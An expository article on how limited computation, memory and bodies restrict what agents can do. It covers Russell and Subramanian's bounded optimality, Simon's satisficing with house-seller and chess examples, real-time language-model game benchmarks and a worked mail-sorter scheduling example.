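# Agency under resource constraints: how limited computation, memory and bodies restrict what an agent can do

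## The behaviours open to a limited agent

In artificial intelligence, economics and the study of animal behaviour, an agent is anything that receives observations from its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat is a very simple agent. A bird looking for seeds, a person selling a house and a program playing chess are more complicated agents, and each has limits. For example, the bird can fly only so fast, and the chess program has limited time to choose its moves.

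The classical theory of rational choice leaves out most such limits. In the versions developed by Frank Ramsey in 1931 and by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Finding that action takes time and memory, and the situation may change before the agent finishes. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) called for a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) gave exact definitions for part of that programme. Their definitions make it possible to specify which behaviours a given agent could carry out before asking which is best.

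### Observations, actions and the agent function

A small robot in a corridor has a sensor that reads either light or dark and motors that move it either left or right. The robot moves, gets a reading, moves again, and so on. The record of this exchange up to some moment is the history. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call the set of actions and the set of observations together the interface between agent and environment. They require only that both sets be finite and have at least two members.

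An agent function is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every possible sequence of observations, like a table with one row per sequence. Russell and Subramanian define it as a mapping from sequences of percepts (observations) to single actions. Abel and colleagues allow a probability for each action, so that an agent can act at random, and they include the agent's past actions in the history alongside its observations. The environment is the same kind of rule, but it gives the next observation for each history. Together, the agent function and the environment determine what happens, or at least how likely each course of events is.

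The table does not specify whether the agent arrives at its entries by planning, by reflex or by looking up the answer. Russell and Subramanian leave this out on purpose, so planning and reasoning count only for what they add to the agent's behaviour, and the definition also covers systems that do the right thing without either.

### Program, machine and feasible set

To bring the limits in, one has to open the agent up. Russell and Subramanian divide a physical agent into a program, the code that produces the behaviour, and an architecture, the fixed hardware that runs the code one time step after another. "Machine" is the shorter word for the hardware. The program has an internal state, and this state is all that the agent keeps of its past. In each step the machine takes the program, the present state and the newest observation, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns two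 things:

M(program, state, observation) = (new state, action)

Start the program in its initial state, feed it every possible sequence of observations, note the actions that come out, and the result is an agent function. So each program on a given machine has exactly one agent function, though two different programs may share the same one. The converse fails. For most machines there are agent functions that no program produces. The functions that some program does produce form the feasible set, which Russell and Subramanian write as Feasible(M):

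Feasible(M) = { f : some program l that runs on M has f as its agent function }

An agent's sensors and motors determine which observations and actions are available to it, so the feasible set depends on its body as well as its processor. The set contains every agent function that some program can produce in time on a given machine in a given body. It is usually written Λ, the letter Abel and colleagues use for any non-empty subset of the agents an interface permits.

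The program must decide in time, because a time step ends whether or not it has reached a decision. If it has not, the machine outputs a null action or repeats the previous one, and that action becomes the agent function's entry for that history. A late decision may be based on an observation several steps old.

### Why feasible is narrower than computable

A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output. It is feasible on a given machine only if some program running on that machine returns the right output at the time the function specifies. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess under tournament rules. A program can find the best move in any position by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program's agent function then consists of null actions until its time runs out. The program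 receives the state of the clock as an observation, but its behaviour does not depend on it. A chess player would want the function that scores the most points against real opponents with the clock running, and Russell and Subramanian hold that no possible program produces that function.

Memory also limits how many different programs an agent can run. For example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, of which far fewer play legal chess. This number is enormous but finite, whereas there are infinitely many computable functions.

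This distinction can be measured in language models, the systems behind current chatbots. Most tests pause the environment while the model reasons. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that advance at a fixed rate. If the model has not produced an action when the game advances, the game applies a default, such as carrying on in the same direction. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of words that a model generates one after another, so that the results would not depend on the computer's speed. One of their agents reasoned at length and then executed a plan of several moves. Its score, out of a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when the time allowed per game step was cut from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In the game Snake, it steered into a wall because its plan was based on a position that the snake had already left.

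Cutting the reasoning short at the deadline did not help. In one comparison, a model whose reasoning was cut short scored 0.01, while a model that does not reason at length scored 0.39. The first model scored lower because it usually had not produced an action when it was interrupted.

Later work suggests that such a collapse need not mark the limit of what an agent can do. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, in versions where the game waits for the player. Under high time pressure, 50 tokens per update, this agent lost at least 97% of its reward. They then trained the same model on versions that don't wait. On Snake, at 50 tokens per update, its score on the kinds of task used in training rose from 0.02 to 0.55. The score reached 0.85 when they also fed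 new observations into the model's reasoning as they occurred and gradually increased the time pressure during training.

If we treat the model's trained weights as the program and its generation rate as the machine, the first of these gains came only from changing the program. The function that scored 0.55 was already feasible, but the earlier training had produced a different one. The rest of the gain is harder to assign, because observations that arrive during a calculation change the information available to the program.

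### Fewer actions, or fewer rules for choosing among them

With a gripper, the corridor robot gains a third action, grip. Its abilities can then be reduced in two different ways. One is to remove the gripper. This shrinks the action set, meaning the single moves open to the robot at one moment, from three to two. It also rules out every agent function that calls for gripping in any circumstances, however much computing power the robot has.

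If the robot keeps its gripper but loses its memory, all three moves remain open at every moment, but it can no longer follow any rule that makes its present move depend on an earlier reading, such as "grip if the first reading was dark". Too little computing time likewise leaves every move available but rules out some ways of matching moves to circumstances.

Simon observed in 1955 that an organism's top speed limits the behaviours available to it, and that limits on its computing capacity may constrain its choices in a similar way. Any theory of optimal choice treats some things as fixed, such as the slope of a hill, and lets the agent vary the rest. The fixed things are usually called the environment. Since an animal's top speed is also fixed, Simon concluded that the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism".

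His term "behavior alternatives" covers both single moves and rules. In his comparison with game theory, the alternatives are whole strategies. The distinction matters because an agent that lacks a move needs a new limb or motor, while more memory or a faster processor may be enough for one that lacks a rule.

In research on decisions with incomplete information, an agent function is usually called a "policy", and the second kind of restriction has standard names. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) distinguishes stationary policies, which map the latest observation to an action, from history-dependent policies, which map the whole sequence of observations to an action. Between the two are policies with a fixed set of memory states, which map an observation and a memory state to an action and a next memory state, as the machine step above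 does. With enough memory states, such a policy can imitate any history-dependent policy over a limited number of steps. All these policies choose from the same set of actions.

### A count for three steps

It is easiest to see how much a restriction removes when there are few enough agent functions to count. Suppose the robot, without its gripper, makes three moves and gets a reading after each of the first two. Suppose also that it is deterministic, so the same readings always lead to the same move. It needs one entry for its first move, before any reading. It needs two entries for its second move, one for each possible reading, and four for its third, one for each possible pair of readings. Each of these seven entries can hold either of two moves, so there are 2⁷ = 128 agent functions. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning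 In Decentralized Pomdps*, draw such a function as a tree with seven nodes. The size of the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of possible trees grows doubly exponentially.

Now suppose the robot can use only its latest reading and must follow one fixed rule. The rule specifies one action before any reading, one after light, and one after dark, which leaves 2³ = 8 functions. A robot that can only repeat one action has 2. The table adds two intermediate cases, one where the robot knows both its latest reading and how many moves it has made, and one where it knows only the number of moves.

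| What the rule can use | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings so far | 128 | 32,768 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Latest reading and step number | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Latest reading | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Step number | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Nothing (one action repeated) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The size of a feasible set gives only a rough idea of what is in it. At three steps, the robot with only its latest reading and the robot with only a step counter can each implement eight functions, but the two sets share only four. These four fix a first move and then repeat a single move regardless of the readings. Only the first robot can follow the light, and only the second can go left, right, left whatever the sensor shows.

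The same arithmetic applies to the gripper. With three moves and full memory there are 3⁷ = 2,187 functions. Removing the gripper leaves 128, none of which uses it. Removing the memory instead leaves 27, of which 19 use the gripper for at least one input. The robot without a gripper and the robot without memory can each do something the other cannot.

These figures depend on two conventions. First, the robot moves before it has observed anything, as in the scheme of Abel and colleagues, who note that the choice makes no difference to their theory. It does change the figures, which would be 16,384, 4 and 2 if the robot took a reading before each of its three moves. Second, the table does not include the robot's own past moves. If each entry could also depend on them, there would be 21 entries instead of seven, and about two million possible tables. Most of these would produce the same behaviour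 as another table. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) points out that a deterministic agent can work out what it did from what it observed, and a robot that always starts by going left never uses an entry for "after going right". An agent that acts at random needs a record of its own actions, because its observations no longer reveal them.

### Measuring with bits

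Counting behaviours no longer works once an agent may act at random, because even a single entry can hold any of infinitely many probabilities. Information theory offers a different measure, the bit, a word that Shannon (1948) took from J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A device with two stable positions, such as a switch, can store one bit. N such devices can store N bits, since together they have 2ᴺ possible states, so an agent with three bits of memory can be in any of eight internal states.

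The same unit measures uncertainty. Before someone tosses a fair coin, an onlooker is uncertain between two equally likely results, and the size of this uncertainty, its entropy, is one bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten the entropy is lower, about 0.47 bits, because the onlooker can guess well. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The general formula, for results with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

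H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the result is 90% certain, so about 0.47 bits remain, and the mutual information between coin and report is about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the friend were always right, and 0 if the friend reported the toss of an unrelated coin instead. Knowing the report reduces uncertainty about the coin by as much as knowing the coin reduces uncertainty about the report, so mutual information does not by itself show which influenced the other.

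Suppose each of the robot's readings is random, like the toss of a fair coin, and unaffected by its moves. One of the 128 functions copies the first reading in its third move, going left for dark and right for light, so the mutual information between that reading and that move is one bit. It is zero for all eight functions that use only the latest reading. For the two that repeat a single action, no reading shares any information with any move. Two measures of an agent are based on quantities like these. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions can carry into its later observations, and plasticity is the information that its observations carry into its later actions.

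### Loss and standard

Any limit on an agent raises two questions. What does the limit remove? And by what standard should one then judge the agent?

The answers can differ, because losing functions reduces a robot's success only if it needed them. Suppose that in one corridor the robot's first reading shows which of two doors is open, its second reading is always dark, and its third move takes it through a door. With full memory, the robot can succeed every time. If it has only its latest reading, its third move is always the same, so it succeeds half the time when each door is equally likely to be open. In a second corridor, where the second reading repeats the first, the robot without memory can do as well as one with full memory. The limit removes the same 120 functions in both corridors, but the robot needs none of them in the second.

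Russell and Subramanian place the score outside the agent for a related reason. It is part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. This leaves open which functions the agent should be compared with. The forgetful robot in the first corridor fails half the time, which is worse than the best of all 128 functions, but none of the eight functions it could have followed does better.

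Nearly every real machine falls short of the first standard, the classical one, in a way that no programmer could fix. Russell and Subramanian adopt the second, which they call bounded optimality. Under this standard, an agent should run the program that scores best among all those its machine can run. This is a fairer test, but applying it requires knowing what the feasible set contains, which is hard to find out for anything larger than a toy problem. For example, before the language model was retrained on Snake, an observer might well have thought its score of 0.02 was the best possible with 50 tokens.

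## A house seller and a chess player: choosing without examining every option

In 1955 Simon described an agent that sets a minimum acceptable level in advance and takes the first option that reaches it, instead of looking for the best one. He called this the aspiration level, a term borrowed from psychology. A year later, in a paper about an organism that searches for food, he named this way of choosing satisficing.

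### What the classical rules require

Simon's model starts with A, the set of alternatives objectively open to the agent. The agent considers only the alternatives in Å, a subset of A that may be much smaller. Each alternative a has a set of possible outcomes, Sₐ, and the payoff V(s) is the value of outcome s to the agent. The agent may also know Pₐ(s), the probability that a leads to s.

Three classical rules use these elements. Suppose a homeowner can sell privately for $16,000, or hold an auction that is equally likely to bring $10,000 or $30,000. Under the max-min rule, the owner assumes the worst about each alternative and picks the one whose worst outcome is best:

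choose a to maximise min V(s), over the outcomes s in Sₐ

The owner then sells privately, because the auction might bring only $10,000. The probabilistic rule is to maximise expected utility:

choose a to maximise Σ Pₐ(s) V(s)

This favours the auction, which has an expected price of $20,000. The certainty rule applies when each alternative has one known outcome, and the agent chooses the alternative with the highest payoff.

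To follow these rules, the agent must list every possible outcome, so nothing unforeseen can happen. It must also assign each outcome a payoff and rank all the payoffs on one scale. The probabilistic rule requires it to attach probabilities to the outcomes as well. Applying the rules to Å instead of A leaves fewer alternatives to work through, but the demands for each one are the same. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or can, perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. He admitted that his own alternative rested on casual observation, and that he could not rule out that the unconscious mind decides better than the conscious one.

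### Good enough or not

His first simplification is to let payoffs take only a few values. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The payoff can then be 1 for a satisfactory price and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. In chess, the payoff can take three values, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The seller counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, although $25,000 is the better price. Simon defended this by pointing out that the seller may never face the two offers together. Buyers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before hearing from the next. Even a seller who can compare offers may lose little by rating them only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, if extra money matters less and less above a certain point.

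With such payoffs, the agent can first find a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then look for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. If it finds one, a satisfactory result is certain, and further search cannot improve on a payoff of 1. A planner with a fixed work force and a fixed supply of steel can use the same shortcut. Instead of looking for the best plan, the planner can set a minimum yield and look for a plan that meets it within the limits on labor and steel.

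### The chess player

The agent may not know at the start which outcomes each alternative can lead to. It can find out step by step, and if payoffs have only two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, it can concentrate on the alternatives that look likely to succeed.

Suppose White is choosing a 20th move. White has a rough idea of which positions around move 30 would be clearly won, and picks a move that reaches one of them if Black replies in a certain way. White then checks Black's other replies. Some lead to positions that White had not thought of but now recognises as won, and White adds these to the positions to aim for. If any reply lets Black avoid a lost position, White drops the move and tries another. White only has to notice when a position changes from won to drawn or lost, which is easier than grading every position on a fine scale.

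Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions. He estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, assuming about 32 legal moves at each turn. Because he searched only for a good move, he examined fewer than 100 lines in each position.

This is a huge reduction, but two positions are weak evidence for it. In a 1953 draft, Simon described his test cases as combinations, which in chess are usually forcing sequences that leave the opponent few sensible replies. The reduction might be much smaller in quieter positions. The procedure also works only if players can recognise enough of the won positions as won. A player who has looked at 100 lines can still misjudge whether a position is won, and Simon described the defender's task in the draft as finding lines that the attacker has analysed badly.

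### Payoffs on more than one scale

Some payoffs have no common unit. A person choosing between two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, without any fixed rate for trading one against another. A group whose members want different things has a similar problem. Simon let the payoff be a list of values, V₁, V₂ and so on, with a separate aspiration level k for each. An outcome is satisfactory if

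Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

A job in an unbearable climate then fails however high the salary. Two jobs that both pass can stay unranked.

People seem to make some everyday choices in this way. In an experiment described in *Satisficing*, a review by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked people's eyes as they chose among brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate acceptable level for each attribute predicted the data much more closely than a model based on expected utility. However, people who had found a product that met all their levels kept checking for a while before they stopped, which the simplest version of satisficing does not predict.

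### Levels that rise and fall

An agent that satisfices and examines options in order takes the first acceptable one. If it finds none, it can lower its aspiration level or consider more alternatives. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. The considered set Å can also change, narrowing when search is easy and broadening when it is hard. He called an organism more persistent the more it relies on broadening its search instead of lowering its aspiration level.

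When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which large profits or ruin depended on a very uncertain event, they were reluctant to choose among the alternatives provided and tried to invent safer ones. Whether searching further is worthwhile depends on what it requires and what it yields, and Simon thought that agents generally do not know this.

### The seller's acceptance price

In an appendix, Simon worked out the best strategy for a house seller who knows how likely each offer is on each day and wants the highest expected sale price. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price, takes the highest offer if it exceeds this price, and otherwise keeps the house until the next day. The best acceptance price for any day equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing every offer that day and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. The seller gains by accepting an offer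 only if it exceeds what waiting is expected to bring.

If the house is certain to sell by some final day, the seller can work backwards from that day. Suppose there are three days and one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the most any buyer would pay. On day three the seller accepts any offer, which is 0.5 on average, so the acceptance price for day two is 0.5. On day two, the offer has an even chance of being above 0.5, and such offers average 0.75. Otherwise the seller goes on to day three and expects 0.5. The average of 0.75 and 0.5 is 0.625, so that is the acceptance price for day one.

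For this calculation the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the offers on all later days. Simon thought that a seller without it would start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until one was acceptable, without calculating any probabilities.

Used-car dealers do something very similar. Artinger and colleagues report a 2016 study of the online used-car market in which virtually all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. They cut prices more often in places with more people and more competing dealers, where it takes less time to learn that a price is too high. Because the price depended on how long a car had been on sale, two nearly identical cars at the same dealer could have different prices. A standard economic model of the market matched the average price and the spread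 of prices but did not predict how dealers changed the price of a particular car.

### What a level is worth

To compare aspiration levels, drop the deadline and let each offer cost 0.02 to obtain, for advertising and the seller's time. The offers are still uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller accepts anything at or above a level a, each offer succeeds with probability 1 − a, so the seller needs 1/(1 − a) offers on average. The accepted offers lie evenly between a and 1, so they average (1 + a)/2. The seller's expected proceeds, after costs, are

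(1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a)

| Acceptance level | Offers needed, on average | Average sale price | Average net proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

The best level is 0.8. Suppose the seller could keep an offer of a and ask for one more. The new offer would be better with probability 1 − a, and then by (1 − a)/2 on average, so the expected gain is (1 − a)²/2. At 0.8 this is 0.02, which equals the cost of the offer. The best level also equals the net proceeds, as Simon's appendix implies, because it is what the seller can expect from continuing to search.

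In this example, the best rule is a satisficing rule. As Radner explains in *Satisficing*, the same holds whenever offers come independently from a known distribution and each costs the same amount to obtain. The rule also needs very little memory because, with a fixed level, the seller's decision depends only on the latest offer, just as the corridor robot uses only its latest reading. A seller with a deadline must also keep track of the day.

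Results like this have led some economists to see satisficing as ordinary maximisation with search costs included. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) lists this view among the possible reasons why economists were slow to adopt Simon's approach. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) accepted that the two can be formally equivalent, but replied that a maximising seller has to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex for such calculations. Calculating the best level also takes time, so the seller must decide how long to spend on that calculation too.

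His adjusting seller can do well without the calculation. A seller in the same market who starts at 0.95 and lowers the level by 0.05 after every refusal nets about 0.76 on average, close to the best possible 0.8. Lowering it by only 0.01 still nets about 0.75. The starting point matters more. A seller who starts at 1.5, well above what any buyer would pay, turns down eleven offers before a sale becomes possible and nets about 0.54. So the seller doesn't need to know probabilities but does need a rough idea of what houses sell for.

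The level of 0.8 is also only as good as the assumptions behind it. Simon described two ways to make a hard decision manageable. An agent can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He and three colleagues had used the first approach for factories that face changing orders. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best production rule easy to compute, but for a real factory that rule was at best satisfactory. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

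### Satisficing as a standard

Artinger and colleagues argue that the value of satisficing depends on what the agent can know. Under what they call risk, the agent knows every alternative, outcome and probability. They find that satisficing is then typically inferior to optimising, but mainly in problems that involve no search. Where the agent has to search, the best rule often takes a satisficing form, as it does for the house seller. Satisficing can also be highly effective under uncertainty, where the agent cannot list the possible outcomes in advance, and in problems such as chess, where the outcomes are known but nobody can compute the best choice.

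Much of their evidence comes from prediction. For example, a shop can predict which customers will buy again with a simple rule that expects another purchase from anyone who has bought something within a set number of days. Artinger, Gigerenzer and others tested this kind of rule on 60 datasets and found that it predicted future events better than logistic regression and random forests, two statistical methods that used more of the data. According to the review, a method that estimates many quantities can fit the real pattern closely, but its estimates also pick up chance patterns in a small sample. A rule with one quantity to set may be slightly wrong in a consistent way and still make smaller errors overall. Şimşek and Buckmann found on 63 datasets that this advantage disappears with enough data.

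These results support simple rules in general more than they support satisficing. The shop's rule has a threshold, but it does not involve searching through options and stopping at the first acceptable one. An experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin is closer to Simon's model. They asked people to search through options and indicate throughout which one they preferred. People switched from lower-value to higher-value options and stopped when they found one above their aspiration level. Recording the search matters because an observer who sees only the final choice can explain almost any choice by assuming a suitable aspiration level. Giarlotta and Petralia note that satisficing depends so much on context that it may be unclear what would prove the theory wrong.

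Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing helps to describe how people and firms decide, but they object that it never led to a general prescription for designing limited agents. For some problems the designer can calculate the best aspiration level, but the agent's structure stays the same: it searches until it finds an option that meets that level, and the designer chooses only the level.

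Using a single fixed acceptance level can cost the seller money. For example, a seller may not know whether the local housing market is weak or strong, with each equally likely. Offers are $100,000 or $110,000 in a weak market and $120,000 or $200,000 in a strong one, with equal odds in each case, and each offer costs $1,000 to obtain. An offer of $110,000 shows that the market is weak and that nothing better will come. An offer of $120,000 shows that the market is strong and that $200,000 will probably come soon. The seller should therefore accept $110,000 but refuse $120,000, which no fixed level allows because any level low enough to accept the first offer would also accept the second. This rule nets $153,000 on average, compared with $133,500 for the best fixed level. Radner mentions that in some search problems, an acceptance level can't produce the best rule even if it can depend on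 all earlier offers.

Letting the aspiration level change, as Simon had suggested, recovers most of the loss here. A seller can hold out for $200,000 on the first offer, then drop to $110,000 if that offer shows the market is weak. This nets $152,500. But switching from a fixed level to a changing one alters the agent's design, and the satisficing rule doesn't specify how to do that. Artinger and colleagues likewise found that few models of satisficing under uncertainty specify how aspiration levels form or adjust.

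Simon acknowledged in 1955 that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. For the house seller who pays 0.02 per offer, that criterion can be average net proceeds, which range from 0.48 to 0.8 for the satisficing rules in the table.

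## A mail sorter working against the clock

The house seller can spend an evening working out an acceptance price before the first buyer calls. A machine that sorts letters has only a few seconds for each one, and the next letter may arrive while it is still computing. Russell and Subramanian chose such a machine as their main example. It is simple enough that they could find a program for it and prove that no other program of the same type does better.

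### Choosing programs instead of actions

The designer supplies a score, U(f, E), for how well agent function f does in environment E. If the agent may meet several environments, each with probability p(E), the value of f is its average score:

V(f) = Σ p(E) U(f, E)

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest value of all:

choose f to maximise V(f), over all agent functions f

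This formula does not include the machine. The best agent function for a letter sorter sends each letter to the right bin the moment it arrives, but no machine can do that because reading an address takes time. In most realistic tasks, the best function under this formula is outside the feasible set.

Much artificial intelligence research has aimed at a weaker property, which Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started computing. A sorter that reads every address correctly but needs an hour per letter is calculatively rational, and so is the chess program that loses on time while it searches to the end of the game. Programmers often start from such a design and then look for shortcuts. Russell and Subramanian suspected that this is a poor way to find the best program for a real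 machine, but said they had not proved it.

An agent could also work out, before each decision, how much computing the decision deserves. But this metareasoning takes time of its own. Russell and Subramanian instead leave the optimising to the designer, who compares whole programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program solves this problem:

choose l to maximise V(l, M), over all programs l that machine M can run

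Here V(l, M) is the value of the agent function that l produces on M. The formula needs no separate penalty for computing time, because a slow program produces late or null actions, which already lower its score.

### The best chess program for eight megabytes

Unlike a perfectly rational agent, a bounded-optimal one is always possible. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory, playing chess under tournament rules. A vast but finite number of programs fit in that memory, and each would have an average score against a given population of grandmasters. At least one program must therefore have the highest average score, and any program with that score is bounded-optimal.

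In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls wanting a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for an agent that cannot calculate what it should do. One can still ask which program would do best on average over the decisions the agent will face.

The argument doesn't show how to find the program. Nobody can try every program that fits in eight megabytes, and Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" which one was best. They turned instead to a machine that can run far fewer programs.

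### Letters and networks

The sorter scans the address on a letter, reads the zip code and sends the letter to a bin. Each letter is a separate episode, which starts when the letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it to a bin. One letter doesn't affect the next, so a program that does better on single letters also does better on a day's mail. A letter scores 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also put a letter in a reject bin, which scores 0 or more.

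A program for this machine is a fixed sequence of decision procedures. In the sorter, most of these are neural networks that read zip codes. Each procedure has a run time, tᵢ, and a quality, qᵢ, which is the average score of the action it recommends. For a network, the quality is the probability that it reads the zip code correctly. The machine runs the procedures one after another on the same image. When time runs out or the sequence ends, it carries out the action recommended by the finished procedure with the highest quality.

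When the next letter arrives, the machine gets a signal that time is up and can act at once, so it never jams. Rejection counts as a procedure that takes no time, so the machine can always fall back on it. Unlike the language model whose reasoning was cut short in the real-time games, the sorter can have a useful answer ready early by finishing a quick procedure before it starts a slow one.

The deadline signal makes the problem much easier. Russell and Subramanian leave out tasks without one, such as deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk being beaten to publication.

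### When one procedure is enough

Suppose the machine has three procedures. The quick one has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the medium one has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the slow one has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds for each letter, that is the medium procedure. If the program ran the quick procedure first, the medium one would not finish until the seventh second, after the deadline.

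One procedure is also enough if there is no deadline but every second has a fixed cost c, as when a taxi is waiting outside. The machine should then run the procedure with the highest value of

qᵢ − c tᵢ

If each second subtracts 0.05 from the result's value, quick nets 0.1, medium nets 0.25 and slow nets 0.35, so the machine should run slow. Russell and Subramanian note that no real task loses value at a constant rate for ever, since losses cannot grow without limit, but a constant rate is a useful approximation over short periods.

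### An uncertain deadline

An uncertain deadline can make it worth running several procedures. To compare sequences, Russell and Subramanian use a performance profile, which gives the quality of the machine's answer at every moment:

Q(t) = the highest quality among the procedures that have finished by time t

The profile is a staircase that rises each time a better procedure finishes. If one sequence's profile is never lower than another's, that sequence is at least as good whenever the deadline comes. Otherwise, which sequence is better depends on when the deadline is likely to come, because each step counts in proportion to the probability that the deadline falls on it.

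Let the deadline be equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and suppose the machine runs quick, then medium, then slow. Quick finishes at 2 seconds and medium at 7. Slow would finish at 14, which is always too late. The answer is worth 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if it falls between 7 and 10. The value of the sequence is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

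Medium alone does just as well. It finishes at 5 seconds, in time for half of all deadlines, so its value is also 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If quick took 1 second instead of 2, running it before medium would raise the value to 0.30. The table gives the value of every selection of procedures when they are run in order from lowest quality to highest.

| Procedures run | Quick takes 2 seconds | Quick takes 1 second |
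|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.30 |

If quick runs first, the machine already has an answer worth 0.2 during the 5 seconds that medium runs, which adds 0.2 × 5/10 = 0.1. But medium finishes 2 seconds later, which loses 0.5 × 2/10 = 0.1, so the two effects cancel out. If quick takes only 1 second, the delay loses 0.05 and the gain is still 0.1.

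With a uniform deadline, running quick before medium helps only if quick provides more quality per second of run time than medium. In the original example, all three procedures provide exactly 0.1 per second, which is why so many programs tie.

No program on this machine can score above 0.25 with these procedures and this deadline, so a sorter that scores 0.25 is bounded-optimal. It still falls well short of the perfectly rational sorter, which would score 1 on every letter.

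### Building the best sequence

With three procedures, a designer can check every sequence by hand. With many more, the designer can narrow the search by considering only sequences in which quality rises from each procedure to the next. At least one of these is always a best sequence, because a procedure that runs after a better one never changes the answer and only delays whatever follows. The designer therefore only has to choose which procedures to include. This still leaves 2ⁿ selections from n procedures, or about a trillion for 40.

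The other fact is that the value of a longer sequence follows from the value of a shorter one. Suppose a sequence ends with procedure k, and the designer adds a better procedure i that finishes at time t. The new procedure raises the quality from qₖ to qᵢ, but only if the deadline has not come by time t. If P(t) is the probability that it has, the addition is worth (qᵢ − qₖ)(1 − P(t)). Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure i at time t. Then

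S(i, t) = the largest value of S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ)(1 − P(t)), over all k below i

where k = 0 means that nothing has run yet, with a quality and a value of zero. This method, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, is called dynamic programming.

In the example where quick takes 1 second, quick alone is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Adding medium, which would finish at 6 seconds, contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.12, for a total of 0.30. Adding slow instead, which would finish at 8 seconds, contributes (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.10. Adding slow after medium contributes nothing, since it would finish at 13 seconds. None of these calculations requires re-examining how the machine reached 0.18.

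The time this takes grows with n²L, where L is the sum of all the run times. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million, far less than a trillion. The time grows only with n² if an interruption in the next second is equally likely however long the machine has been running.

The designer does this work once, before the sorter starts, so it takes no time away from the letters.

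### Forty simulated networks

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated sorter. The design that inspired it, which Boser and colleagues described in 1992, used one neural network on a chip. The simulation had 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and a network that ran for t seconds read the zip code correctly with probability

1 − e^(−0.9t)

This curve rises steeply and then flattens. The 1-second network is right 59% of the time, the 2-second network 83% and the 5-second network 99%. The gaps between letters followed a Poisson distribution, which clusters around its mean, and the mean varied from one test to the next.

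They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule was to use a network whose run time equalled the mean gap, so that it finished about half the time. The other was to use a network that finished in 90% of cases. All the programs could reject a letter if no network had finished.

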